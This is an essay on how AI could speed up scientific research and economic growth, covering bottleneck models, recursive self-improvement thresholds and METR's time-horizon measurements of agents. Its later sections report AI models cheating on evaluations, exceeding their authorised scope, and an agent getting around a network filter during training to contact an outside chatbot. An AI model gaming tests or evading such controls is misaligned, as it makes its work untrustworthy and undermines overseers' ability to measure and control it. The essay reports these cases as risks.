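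So far AI has mostly sped up the work that was already easiest to do on a computer. In Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), economists examined 207,000 research sessions with the company's AI model, Claude. IT之家's Chinese news report on the study, *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026), compares these sessions with how researchers spend their working time. Collecting data takes 28.6% of their time but made up only 11.5% of the sessions. Writing and communication take 16% of their time and made up 32% of the sessions. Forming ideas and hypotheses takes 7.1% of their time and made up 4.2% of the sessions.

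Scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a strong need for ways to check AI output. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) also describes heavy use of AI but less help in the laboratory. The task model predicts such a backlog when ideas become easier to generate but not to test. The backlog also makes better testing more valuable, which gives laboratories a reason to automate testing.

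*AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026) divides research into generating questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them, and multiplies the productivity of the four stages together. Oettl concludes that a bottleneck at any stage constrains the whole process. But when the stages are multiplied, doubling the productivity of one doubles the total however low the others are, so unlimited growth in idea generation would bring unlimited progress even if testing stayed slow. A growing pile of untested hypotheses better fits an elasticity of substitution between stages below 1, in which case slow testing would limit progress however fast ideas grew.

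The need for human judgment may be an obstacle, as well as laboratory work. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, treat human judgment as indispensable for some tasks, particularly where data are sparse. Their examples are weighing trade-offs, understanding context and abductive inference, which means inferring the best explanation from incomplete evidence. In their model, gains from better AI grow with the share of scientists who are expert in using it. The model describes partial replacement well, but it cannot show that full replacement is impossible, because the need for human judgment is one of its assumptions.

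### Faster tasks and finished work

Software offers a good test, since its makers can count both the work that goes in and the products that come out. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise correspondingly, according to the MIT Sloan School's account of the study, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

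The task model predicts a gap of about this size. If people kept to their old tasks and coding activity rose by the full 180%, a 30% rise in releases would mean that coding made up about 36% of the work behind a release, with reviewing code, testing it and deciding what to build making up the rest. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only 56%. However, developers may still be adjusting, and releases may now contain more than they used to.

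Inspired partly by that study, Brand's *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) looked for a similar gap in academic papers. Output per author had risen since November 2022, but mostly because more people were writing papers together. The papers also didn't seem to contain more results, based on counts of figures, tables and theorems.

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (2024), the largest study of AI in science, finds much bigger gains for individuals. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025, excluding computer science and mathematics. Mint's *AI in research may boost individual success, but limit scientific exploration* reports that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not. Part of this difference may arise because productive scientists adopt new tools sooner. AI adoption also shrank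 the range of topics studied by 4.63%, which suggests that AI draws scientists towards questions with plentiful data, where several of them may make the same discovery.

In Anthropic's study, lead authors Johannes Hermle, Ben Jones and Lukas Althoff also present scenarios for how AI could change research output in different fields. According to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026), they estimate that broad adoption of current AI could double output in some fields. If AI did all the work that requires no physical activity, output could rise as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics, but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology.

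The time researchers spend collecting data gives a rough check on these figures. Suppose AI did everything except data collection, at unlimited speed. With an elasticity of 0.5, research output would rise to 3.5 times its current level if the people collecting data got no extra help, and to 12 times if all other researchers joined them. The estimates for chemistry and biology are close to the lower number. However, some data collection needs no laboratory, and the 28.6% of time spent collecting data is an average over fields that differ greatly.

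Explosive growth would require technology to improve about 15 times as fast as it does now. In the most favourable scenario, computer science and statistics would barely reach that multiple, and only at first. Biology and chemistry would fall far short, and growth in the whole economy depends on progress in many fields at once.

In these scenarios, AI does not fully replace researchers, because people still do the physical work. Anthropic also surveyed 528 scientists, all active AI users and most in the life and health sciences. About 40% expected AI to conduct entire research projects without human direction by 2030. That share might well have been lower among scientists who do not use AI.

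## When automated research would keep speeding itself up

AI could take over every research task without making growth accelerate. A large number of AIs doing research would advance technology quickly at first, but each advance makes the next one harder to find. Progress keeps speeding up only if better technology adds enough research effort to make up for this growing difficulty.

### The condition for acceleration

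In the ideas equation, technology grows at the rate R^λ × A^(−β), where R is research effort and A is technology. Suppose AI does all the research, and research effort rises in proportion to technology. AI software comes closest to this. If A measures how much work the software gets out of a computer, doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Putting A in place of R gives

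growth rate of technology = A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, growth speeds up as technology improves. If they are equal, growth is constant, and if λ is smaller, growth fades. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for cases where better technology brings faster growth while all outside inputs, such as human labour, stay fixed.

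Each doubling of technology multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). The table applies this to two hypothetical fields where λ is 0.6 and to a third in which a fixed number of people do the research. In all three, the first doubling takes a year.

| | AI researchers, β = 0.5 | AI researchers, β = 0.75 | Fixed human staff, β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for each doubling, compared with the last | 7% less | 11% more | 68% more |
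| Time for the first ten doublings | 7.5 years | 16.7 years | 264 years |
| Time for the eleventh doubling | 6 months | 2.8 years | 181 years |

A small difference in β therefore determines whether growth accelerates. But the middle column shows that a feedback loop too weak to cause acceleration can still produce far faster progress than a fixed human staff could.

Growth in the left-hand column also accelerates less dramatically than the word "explosion" suggests. The formula reaches infinity after about 15 years, but growth is only ten times faster than at the start once technology has improved ten-billion-fold. After the first five doublings, growth is 41% faster than at the start, an increase that ordinary ups and downs could hide. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) makes the related criticism that the equation doesn't show how uncertain the date of an explosion is, or how early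 an observer could tell acceleration from steady exponential growth.

### What falling research productivity shows

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence on how quickly ideas get harder to find. The paper calculates research productivity by dividing economic growth by the number of researchers, adjusted for how much research they effectively do. If the number of researchers rises eightfold and growth stays the same, each researcher must be contributing an eighth as much growth as before.

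Bloom and colleagues' most famous case is computer chips. Under Moore's law, the density of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. By the time of the study, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, they found that research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep growth steady. Research productivity also fell in every industry, product and group of firms they examined.

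β depends on how much progress the extra research effort produced, as well as on how fast research productivity fell. Over roughly four decades, chip density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled just over four times, so each doubling of effort produced almost five doublings of density. In the economy as a whole, a doubling of effort raised the level of technology by only about 25%. Chip research therefore has far milder diminishing returns than research across the economy, even though its productivity fell slightly faster.

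The economy-wide figure counts heavily against an explosion. It corresponds to a λ of 1 and a β of 3.1. If AI did all research and research effort rose in proportion to technology, each doubling of technology would take more than four times as long as the one before.

However, Bloom and colleagues measured how hard ideas are to find, which is little help in predicting how many researchers there will be. Their summary of the study attributes exponential growth to large increases in research effort that offset its declining productivity. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* draws the same lesson from the paper for readers outside economics. In the past, the supply of suitable people limited those increases. If firms could manufacture AI researchers, effort could double every 18 months instead of every 13 years, fast enough for explosive growth at a β of 3. That would depend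 on how much of the extra output goes into making more researchers, and on whether progress in chips, where diminishing returns are mild, can speed up progress in other technologies.

### Several technologies and one economy

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, put both possibilities into one model. They call growth "explosive" if it accelerates, whatever its level. The January 2026 version, *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, builds the argument from simple cases. It starts with the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1966 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Davidson and colleagues reply that if improvements get harder quickly enough, such a machine will improve itself more and more slowly.

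They then add a second technology. Better chips help researchers write better AI software, and better software helps them design chips. Google DeepMind's AlphaChip, for example, has reportedly helped lay out every new generation of Google's AI chips since 2020. Let β_S and β_H measure diminishing returns in software and hardware research. Let φ_S measure how strongly better hardware speeds up software research, and φ_H how strongly better software speeds up hardware research. When both fields have diminishing returns, their condition for accelerating growth simplifies to

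φ_S × φ_H > β_S × β_H

If both values of β are 0.5, neither field accelerates by itself. With spillovers of 0.6 in each direction, the left side is 0.36 and the right side is 0.25, so the two fields accelerate together. A researcher who studied only one of the fields would wrongly conclude that it could not accelerate.

The next addition is investment, since part of the extra output from better technology buys more machines. If workers earn 60% of income, a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises output and the stock of machines by about 1.7%. When machines do the research, research effort therefore grows 1.7 times as fast as technology, and growth accelerates if

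λ / (labour's share of income) > β

With λ at 1, the left side is 1.7, still well below the economy-wide β of 3.1. If machines took over enough production to cut labour's share to 30%, the left side would rise to 3.3 and growth would accelerate. The condition is currently far from met because machines contribute little to research, and Davidson and colleagues use a λ of only 0.1 for them.

The same loop matters for financing AI. According to Davidson and colleagues, the full cost of building a frontier AI model has grown about tenfold every two years. If that continued, a single model in 2028 would cost more than 1% of American output. Spending on AI cannot outgrow the economy for long unless AI makes the economy grow faster.

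In the full model, AI can do a share of the tasks in four sectors: software research, hardware research, all other research, and the production of goods and services. Growth accelerates when the feedback loops through these sectors add up to more than 1. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about their paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write that this condition means a dollar spent on running AI must ultimately return more than a dollar of output.

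### Where the 13% comes from

To put numbers on the condition, Davidson and colleagues need the ratio λ/β for each kind of research. This is also the number of doublings of a technology that one doubling of research effort buys in the long run. From Bloom and colleagues they take a ratio of 5 for hardware and 0.32 for technology in general. For software they use about 1, the middle of a range of 0.83 to 1.3 from chess programs and computer vision. The condition becomes

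1 × software + 5 × hardware + 0.53 × other research + 1 × production > 1

where each word stands for the share of that sector's tasks that AI does. The weight of 0.53 is 0.32 divided by labour's 60% share of income, because investment amplifies what better technology does for output. Production has a weight of 1 because an economy of machines that build machines grows at a constant rate even with frozen technology, so any further push makes it accelerate.

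| Sectors in which AI does some of the tasks | Share of tasks at which growth starts to accelerate |
|---|---|
| Software research only | about 100% |
| Software research and production | 50% |
| Hardware research only | 20% |
| Hardware research and production | 17% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% |
| All four sectors | 13% |

In the same model, AI doing 8% of the tasks in all four sectors would double the economy's long-run growth rate. The effect is small at first and then rises steeply, because the loops multiply one another.

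The low threshold depends mostly on hardware. Without any automation of hardware research, AI would have to do about 40% of the tasks in the other three sectors. Yet the ratio of 5 comes from half a century of Moore's law, and Davidson and colleagues warn that it may not last. The most advanced chips already have features that the industry labels 2 nanometres, which may be close to the physical limit.

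Davidson and colleagues presented this work in April 2025 as slides titled *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* In the January 2026 version, they conclude that automating software research alone would barely reach the threshold. That version set bottlenecks aside and did not simulate how growth would unfold. The later version, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, adds a simulation based on recent trends in AI. In the simulation, output reaches infinity within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, which brings the sum in the condition to about 1.3. They also find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

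The column keeps the 13% threshold but says automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in production. The January version put that ratio at about five, and gave ten as the ratio between hardware research and other research. Only the ratio of five is consistent with the 13% threshold, because with a weight of ten for hardware and the other weights unchanged, growth would accelerate once AI did 8% of tasks.

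The 13% figure also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, which lets rapid progress in a few tasks raise total research output without limit. Evidence on research teams points to about 0.5. At that value, if AI did 13% of research tasks infinitely fast and then took over no more, output would rise by 15% if people stayed at their old tasks and by 32% if they all moved to the remaining ones. Research would not keep accelerating after that. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks matter. Their claim still holds only if AI keeps taking over new tasks quickly, so automating 13% of them is not enough by itself.

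Crossing the threshold also doesn't determine how soon growth would explode. According to the column, output near the threshold may take many decades to reach infinity, even in theory. In the one-technology formula, if λ exceeds β by 0.01, the growth rate doubles only after technology has doubled a hundred times. The six-year result leaves out bottlenecks and assumes full automation of software research, so it is a fast extreme case.

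Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each of three loops could keep AI progress accelerating without the other two: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. Producing more chips has the highest odds, but it is also the loop that needs factories. Forethought is the research organisation where Davidson works, and the odds are the authors' judgments, informed by the paper's mathematics.

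### Can human data describe AI researchers?

Every value of λ and β so far comes from research by people. Davidson and colleagues assume that these values depend on the process of discovery, not on who does the research. But they also give a reason to doubt this, which is that the average researcher probably gets less able as a country moves more of its population into research. Some of the measured decline in research productivity would then come from weaker recruits rather than from ideas getting harder to find. If the 18-fold rise in chip researchers had halved their average ability, effective effort would have risen only ninefold, and the ratio of 5 would become more than 6. AI researchers are copies, so their average ability need not fall as their number grows.

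Philip Trammell, Korinek's co-author on the survey of growth models and now head of economics at Epoch AI, points out that copies of one model also share the same biases, which could slow research. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. More varied AI systems would reduce the problem, and he expects developers to build them eventually.

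The estimates may therefore be too high or too low. Small errors matter for software, because full automation of software research would accelerate growth without help from other sectors at the high end of the range but not at the low end. For the economy as a whole, the ratio is so far below 1 that moderate errors would not change the result.

### How many researchers can work at once

Another problem is that the equation treats λ as constant however many researchers there are. With λ at 0.6, a million times as many researchers make progress about 4,000 times as fast, so they would finish a ten-year project in under a day. Trammell (2026) considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He imagines engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers join, they will not double it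 in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, usually over several rounds.

In Trammell's model, effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer: researchers and their equipment, or the technology for dividing up their work. An accurate simulator of the factory would be a technology of this kind, since it lets engineers test many changes at once. So would software that coordinates a team of AI agents. Three outcomes are possible:

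- If this technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual result holds.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than the technological frontier, growth still explodes, only later.
- If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

AI researchers would probably work together better than people do, because they can start with the same knowledge and share code and experimental records without years of training. Trammell thinks this could bring a large jump in how many researchers can usefully work at once. But there would still be a limit, because some computations would have to wait for the results of others. Each AI researcher could also become more capable, which would speed up research without adding more researchers.

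Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but he thinks the usual evidence for one, and especially for its timing, is incomplete. It leaves out how soon additional researchers begin to duplicate each other's work, which nobody has measured well. He suggests measuring this by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently.

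### A rival theory of growth

The calculations so far rest on semi-endogenous growth theory, in which progress gets harder as technology advances. Trammell worries that people who study AI's effect on growth have relied too heavily on this theory. He examines the main alternative in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*.

Both theories try to explain why growth stayed steady while the number of researchers soared. In second-wave models, a constant number of researchers working on a product can cut its production cost at a constant rate forever. When the population grows, firms develop more products, so the number of researchers per product stays the same. Consumers get more variety, but the growth rate does not keep rising. Economy-wide research productivity falls because research effort is spread over more products, not because ideas have become harder to find.

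Bloom and colleagues tried to rule this out by showing that research productivity also falls for individual products. According to Trammell, Aghion and others replied that firms may work on a product until it gets too hard to improve, then replace it with a new one that has more room for improvement. Research on each product would then show diminishing returns even if research as a whole did not.

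In second-wave models, research effort per product drives growth, so an economy could grow ever faster by concentrating its researchers on fewer and fewer products. Trammell shows that almost all of these models allow infinite output in an arbitrarily short time if the range of products shrinks quickly enough. He sees two ways to make sense of this strange result, and they lead to opposite conclusions about AI.

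One possibility is that adding researchers soon stops helping, so the cost of making a product can fall only so fast however many people or machines work on it. In that case, full automation would still make growth accelerate, as machines built more machines more and more efficiently, but only gradually. Even if efficiency improved by 5% a year, growth would take more than a decade to climb from 15% to 30%.

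The other possibility is that economies have wasted most of their research on trivial variety, because each inventor needs their own product to make a profit. In that case, AI researchers who coordinated well could bring extremely fast growth even if they were no smarter or more numerous than human researchers were generations ago. Trammell finds this much less plausible, because any country or large company could have tried coordinating human researchers this way.

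His best guess is that most, but not all, of the decline in research productivity comes from ideas getting harder to find. The rival theory therefore widens the range of possible outcomes, and its more believable version slows an explosion without preventing it. Under that version, however, an explosion requires machines to do the work of production as well as research.

### Infinity and the end of ideas

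Any formula that reaches infinity must fail somewhere. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) identifies two limits that the standard equations leave out. One round of improvements takes some minimum time to lead to the next, which limits how fast technology can grow, and there is also a limit to how good technology can get. The standard equations have neither limit because their diminishing returns slow progress but can never stop it.

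With both limits in place, progress starts at the pace of human research and speeds up as AI takes over more of the work. It then settles at a very fast but constant rate, and finally levels off. Growth could still pass 30% a year while it is accelerating. Davidson and colleagues also interpret their condition as the start of a temporary acceleration.

The more λ exceeds β, the less technology has to improve to speed up its own growth, and the less likely it is to reach a limit first. In the first example, where λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, technology has to improve ten-billion-fold for its growth rate to rise tenfold, so a limit could easily come first. If AI did all chip research at the historical rate of return, with λ at 1 and β at 0.2, an 18-fold improvement in chips would be enough for the same tenfold rise. Even that may not be possible if transistors cannot shrink much further, though better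 designs could provide some of the improvement.

Ideas might also run out altogether. Aghion and his co-authors raise this worry when they say that AI would not change which ideas there are to discover. The evidence from Bloom and colleagues shows that each new idea takes more effort to find, not that none are left, and more AI researchers can supply more effort.

Another answer, from second-wave theory, is that when a product has little room left for improvement, researchers can move to developing a different one. But research productivity still halves every 13 years in the figures for the whole American economy, which already include every such move. A second-wave theorist would reply that this is because the number of products is growing. If the cause is instead that ideas are getting harder to find, moving to new products has helped in the past but has not stopped research from getting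 harder.

Explosive growth would need only a finite supply of new ideas. For output to grow by 30% a year for a decade with a constant workforce, technology would have to become about six times as good. At 1.3% a year, the rate of technological progress behind the growth in American incomes, that would take about 140 years. Nobody can show in advance that the necessary ideas exist, but the United States has made roughly that much progress since the late nineteenth century.

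## What running a research project demands of an AI agent

Growth models assume that an AI researcher can take a problem and return with a result. Most tests of AI agents check whether an agent can finish a long task, which is easier because the task, however long, has a clear goal and a way to tell whether the answer is right. A research project starts from a loosely stated goal, its plan changes as results come in, and its success is hard to check. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that much ordinary office work has these features too. It can be unclear what needs doing, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well.

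### Six months in a battery laboratory

Suppose a battery maker wants its electric-car cells to work better in the cold. It gives an agent six months, $200,000, a laboratory and three technicians to help. The project would take a skilled person about 1,000 working hours.

The agent has to turn "cope better with cold" into a research question. Cold cells deliver less energy, charge slowly and wear out faster if charged below freezing, and each problem calls for different research. The agent has to find out which problem matters most to the company, read what others have tried, and choose a question the laboratory can answer in time. It might ask whether adding a chemical to the electrolyte, the liquid between a cell's electrodes, reduces the damage from charging below freezing.

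Agents are still weak at this kind of choice. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, included tasks that need judgment in its November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The staff did see progress, rating newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

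The agent then has to plan the experiments. Battery wear shows up only after many rounds of charging, so the agent should start the slow tests early, screen additives with a quick test, and decide in advance which results would make it drop an additive. It cannot mix liquids itself, so it has to write instructions that a technician can follow. It also has to book testing machines that other teams want and rearrange the schedule when a supplier delivers late.

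In week nine, one additive looks excellent, but only because its cells sat on a shelf where the cold chamber runs five degrees warm. The agent has to be suspicious enough of the result to discover this, or it may spend the remaining months refining an additive that does nothing. To trace the error, it needs a record of where each cell sat, which batches failed and why the plan changed. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so its work in month five depends on how good its notes from month two were.

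The agent also has to spend money well. METR measures this with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI achieves more for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, to speed up training by 1%, though METR considers that figure very uncertain. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, sped up training by about 1% and 1.5%. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise.

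Contestants told METR that most of their time went into ideas that failed. The battery agent must abandon a poor additive early enough to test the next one, without giving up on one that needs another month. If nothing works, it should report that in month four instead of spending the rest of the budget.

Throughout the project, the agent must stay within its authority. It could save a week by taking over another team's test chamber, ordering a hazardous solvent without approval or breaking into a supplier's computer to find a formula. A longer project gives the agent more chances to overstep in these ways, and people notice fewer of its actions.

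### How METR measures a task's length

The best-known measure of how much an agent can do alone is METR's time horizon, which Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Its 80% horizon is shorter because it requires more reliability.

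METR explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one person finishes in an hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. Where it has no reliable timings, METR uses estimates. It then gives the agent six independent attempts at each task.

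Plotting success against the logarithm of human time gives a scatter of points that falls from left to right. METR fits a logistic curve through them, which Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, writes in the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which the chance of success is 50%), and b sets how steeply that chance declines as t increases. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which the same curve passes through 80%.

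METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. An agent's running time would be a poor measure, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and a bad agent can run for days without achieving anything. A 12-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, not to how long an agent works alone. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each take one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier repairs can understand.

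An agent succeeds about half the time across tasks of its horizon's length, but its success rate varies widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Where the measurements stand

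Lee gives METR's estimates for five models. The figure for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

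METR (2026) combined results from its larger suite of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, with its old estimates for the earliest models and found that the time horizon doubled every 196 days, or about six and a half months. Progress has been faster lately, and Newsroom America puts the recent doubling time at four months. The table shows the same change, with the horizon doubling about every six months between GPT-4 and o1 and about every four between o1 and GPT-5.

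The recent figures are much less certain than the old ones. METR's 95% confidence interval is 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos Preview. To locate a horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it solves, but only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that METR, where she works, has more often had to guess how long people take on the longest tasks. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with this suite. In its November update, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

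Cheating causes an even larger uncertainty. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. R&D World gives the results under three ways of scoring:

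- If cheating counts as failure, Sol's 50% horizon is about 11.3 hours.
- If METR discards the attempts that involved cheating, it is 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If cheating counts as success, it is more than 270 hours.

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The lowest and highest are more than four doublings apart, so the choice of scoring rule can change the result as much as a year and a half of progress at the recent pace. The strict rule makes sense for someone who wants an agent to run a project, because an agent that exploits a loophole in a battery wear test has learned nothing about batteries.

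### From a task to a project

A six-month project is about 60 times as long as the 16-hour limit of METR's suite. The simplest way to relate the two is a model that the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of human working time that a task contains. Success then declines like the radioactivity of a decaying substance:

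chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, it succeeds a quarter of the time on tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, and an eighth of the time on tasks three times as long. Its 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 289 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. Opus 4.5 was therefore less reliable on short tasks than a constant failure rate would predict from its performance on long ones.

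The two curves give very different chances of finishing a whole project. Under a constant failure rate, an agent with a 16-hour horizon has about a 4% chance of making a fatal mistake in each working hour, and its chance of completing 1,000 hours is less than one in a billion billion. Under METR's logistic curve, with the slope that fits Opus 4.5, the chance is about 8%. Both figures come from extending a curve far beyond any task METR has timed, so neither is a forecast.

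Ord has since changed his mind. Zhao quotes his 2026 conclusion that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". If that is right, an agent that gets through the first weeks of a project has a good chance of finishing it. But Zhao shows that METR's curve cannot establish this decline, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape even when the failure rate on each task is constant. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 30 hours on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon is a little over two hours, which would imply an 80% horizon of 42 minutes if all tasks were alike. The actual 80% horizon is only 22 minutes. Nearly all the long tasks it completes are easy ones, so its failure rate appears to decline even though it stays constant on each task.

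Zhao's remedy is to compare repeating a task with doubling its length. Succeeding twice at one task is as hard as succeeding once at a task twice as long if the failure rate is constant, but doubling the length is harder if the failure rate rises as work goes on. In METR's original data, doubling the length was harder for all five frontier models that Zhao examined, which suggests that failure rates rise. The result for the newer suite depends on how METR obtained the human times. The pattern could also arise because human time is only a rough measure of difficulty, so Zhao recommends testing agents on the same task at several lengths. Without such tests, nobody knows whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a long project goes on.

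An agent could finish much longer projects if it noticed and fixed more of its errors. To have even odds of finishing a 1,000-hour project, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would have to cut its rate of fatal mistakes from about 4% an hour to 0.07%. It could do so without making fewer mistakes if it caught and repaired just over 98% of those that would otherwise ruin the project.

People could do some of the checking instead. If someone reliably checked each 16-hour piece of work and sent back the half that failed, a 1,000-hour project would need about 125 pieces instead of 63. That may be well worth paying for. But the agent would then be an assistant on a supervised project, and the pace of research would still depend on how quickly people can judge the work.

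### How far away a six-month project is

Going from a 16-hour horizon to a 1,000-hour one takes about six doublings. If each doubling takes four months, an agent would get there in two years, around the spring of 2028. If each takes seven months, it would take three and a half years, until late 2029.

But an agent fails half of its attempts at tasks as long as its 50% horizon. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours. Reaching 1,000 hours from there would take eight doublings, or between two years eight months and four years eight months. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates and expects the same at higher reliability, though it has too few short tasks to measure a 99% horizon.

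Agents could arrive later than this because METR's tasks are tidier than research. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* draws much of its criticism from METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. In METR's tasks, a computer program scores the result, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely tight, and a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt. The battery project differs in all these ways. METR also reports that agents' performance drops substantially when it judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

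METR times people who are new to the problem, like a freelancer in the first week of a job. Someone who knows the project would often finish much sooner, so a 16-hour task may represent far less than 16 hours of a working scientist's time. Naam compares METR's figures with records from inside AI companies, where real requests are vague and draw on earlier work. By his estimate, agents' 80% horizon on such work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after correcting for ambiguous or impossible requests, and nine minutes at Google. An 80% horizon of 1,000 hours is almost 12 doublings from 16 minutes. That would take about four years if the horizon doubled every four months, or seven years if it doubled every seven months. Naam expects even slower progress because he finds that the gap between real work and forecasts is widening.

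Doublings may also become harder. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks were barely more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The harder doublings still came faster than the easy ones, so the recent trend is not an illusion. But doublings vary in difficulty, and nobody has measured how hard they are between 100 hours and 1,000.

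The trend outside software is even less certain. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of work, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth in time horizons, but the horizons differed greatly in length. METR expects horizons across all valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. An agent that can run a six-month software project may therefore be years away from running the battery project.

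But forecasters have recently been too cautious. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, up from about five. A few weeks later METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and by early March she considered her forecasts for software much too conservative. Progress may also speed up if AI helps build better AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and credited AI with most of the increase. Learning to catch mistakes could bring another jump, because halving the number of uncaught mistakes doubles the horizon if the chance of failure stays constant throughout a task.

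Two years looks too short for AI agents to become able to run real research projects unsupervised. That estimate assumes that the recent pace of progress will continue, that a 50% success rate is enough, and that tidy software tasks are representative of research. Four to seven years is a more reasonable range for research done entirely on a computer, though there is a real chance it will take less time or more.

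### Staying within authority

An agent with a long enough time horizon might still be unfit to work alone. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating only spoiled a test, but the same behavior in a laboratory could lead an agent to spend money it was not given or access systems it was told not to enter.

OpenAI held back models for this reason in 2026. In September, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The Press Trust of India reported the same month that OpenAI had paused most training and other use of its most capable models with tools, after an agent in a training run got around a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The delay was short, since Zvi Mowshowitz was reviewing GPT-6.2 Astra in his newsletter *AI #197* in early December. But it shows that a developer may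 keep a model from working unsupervised even when the model can do the work.

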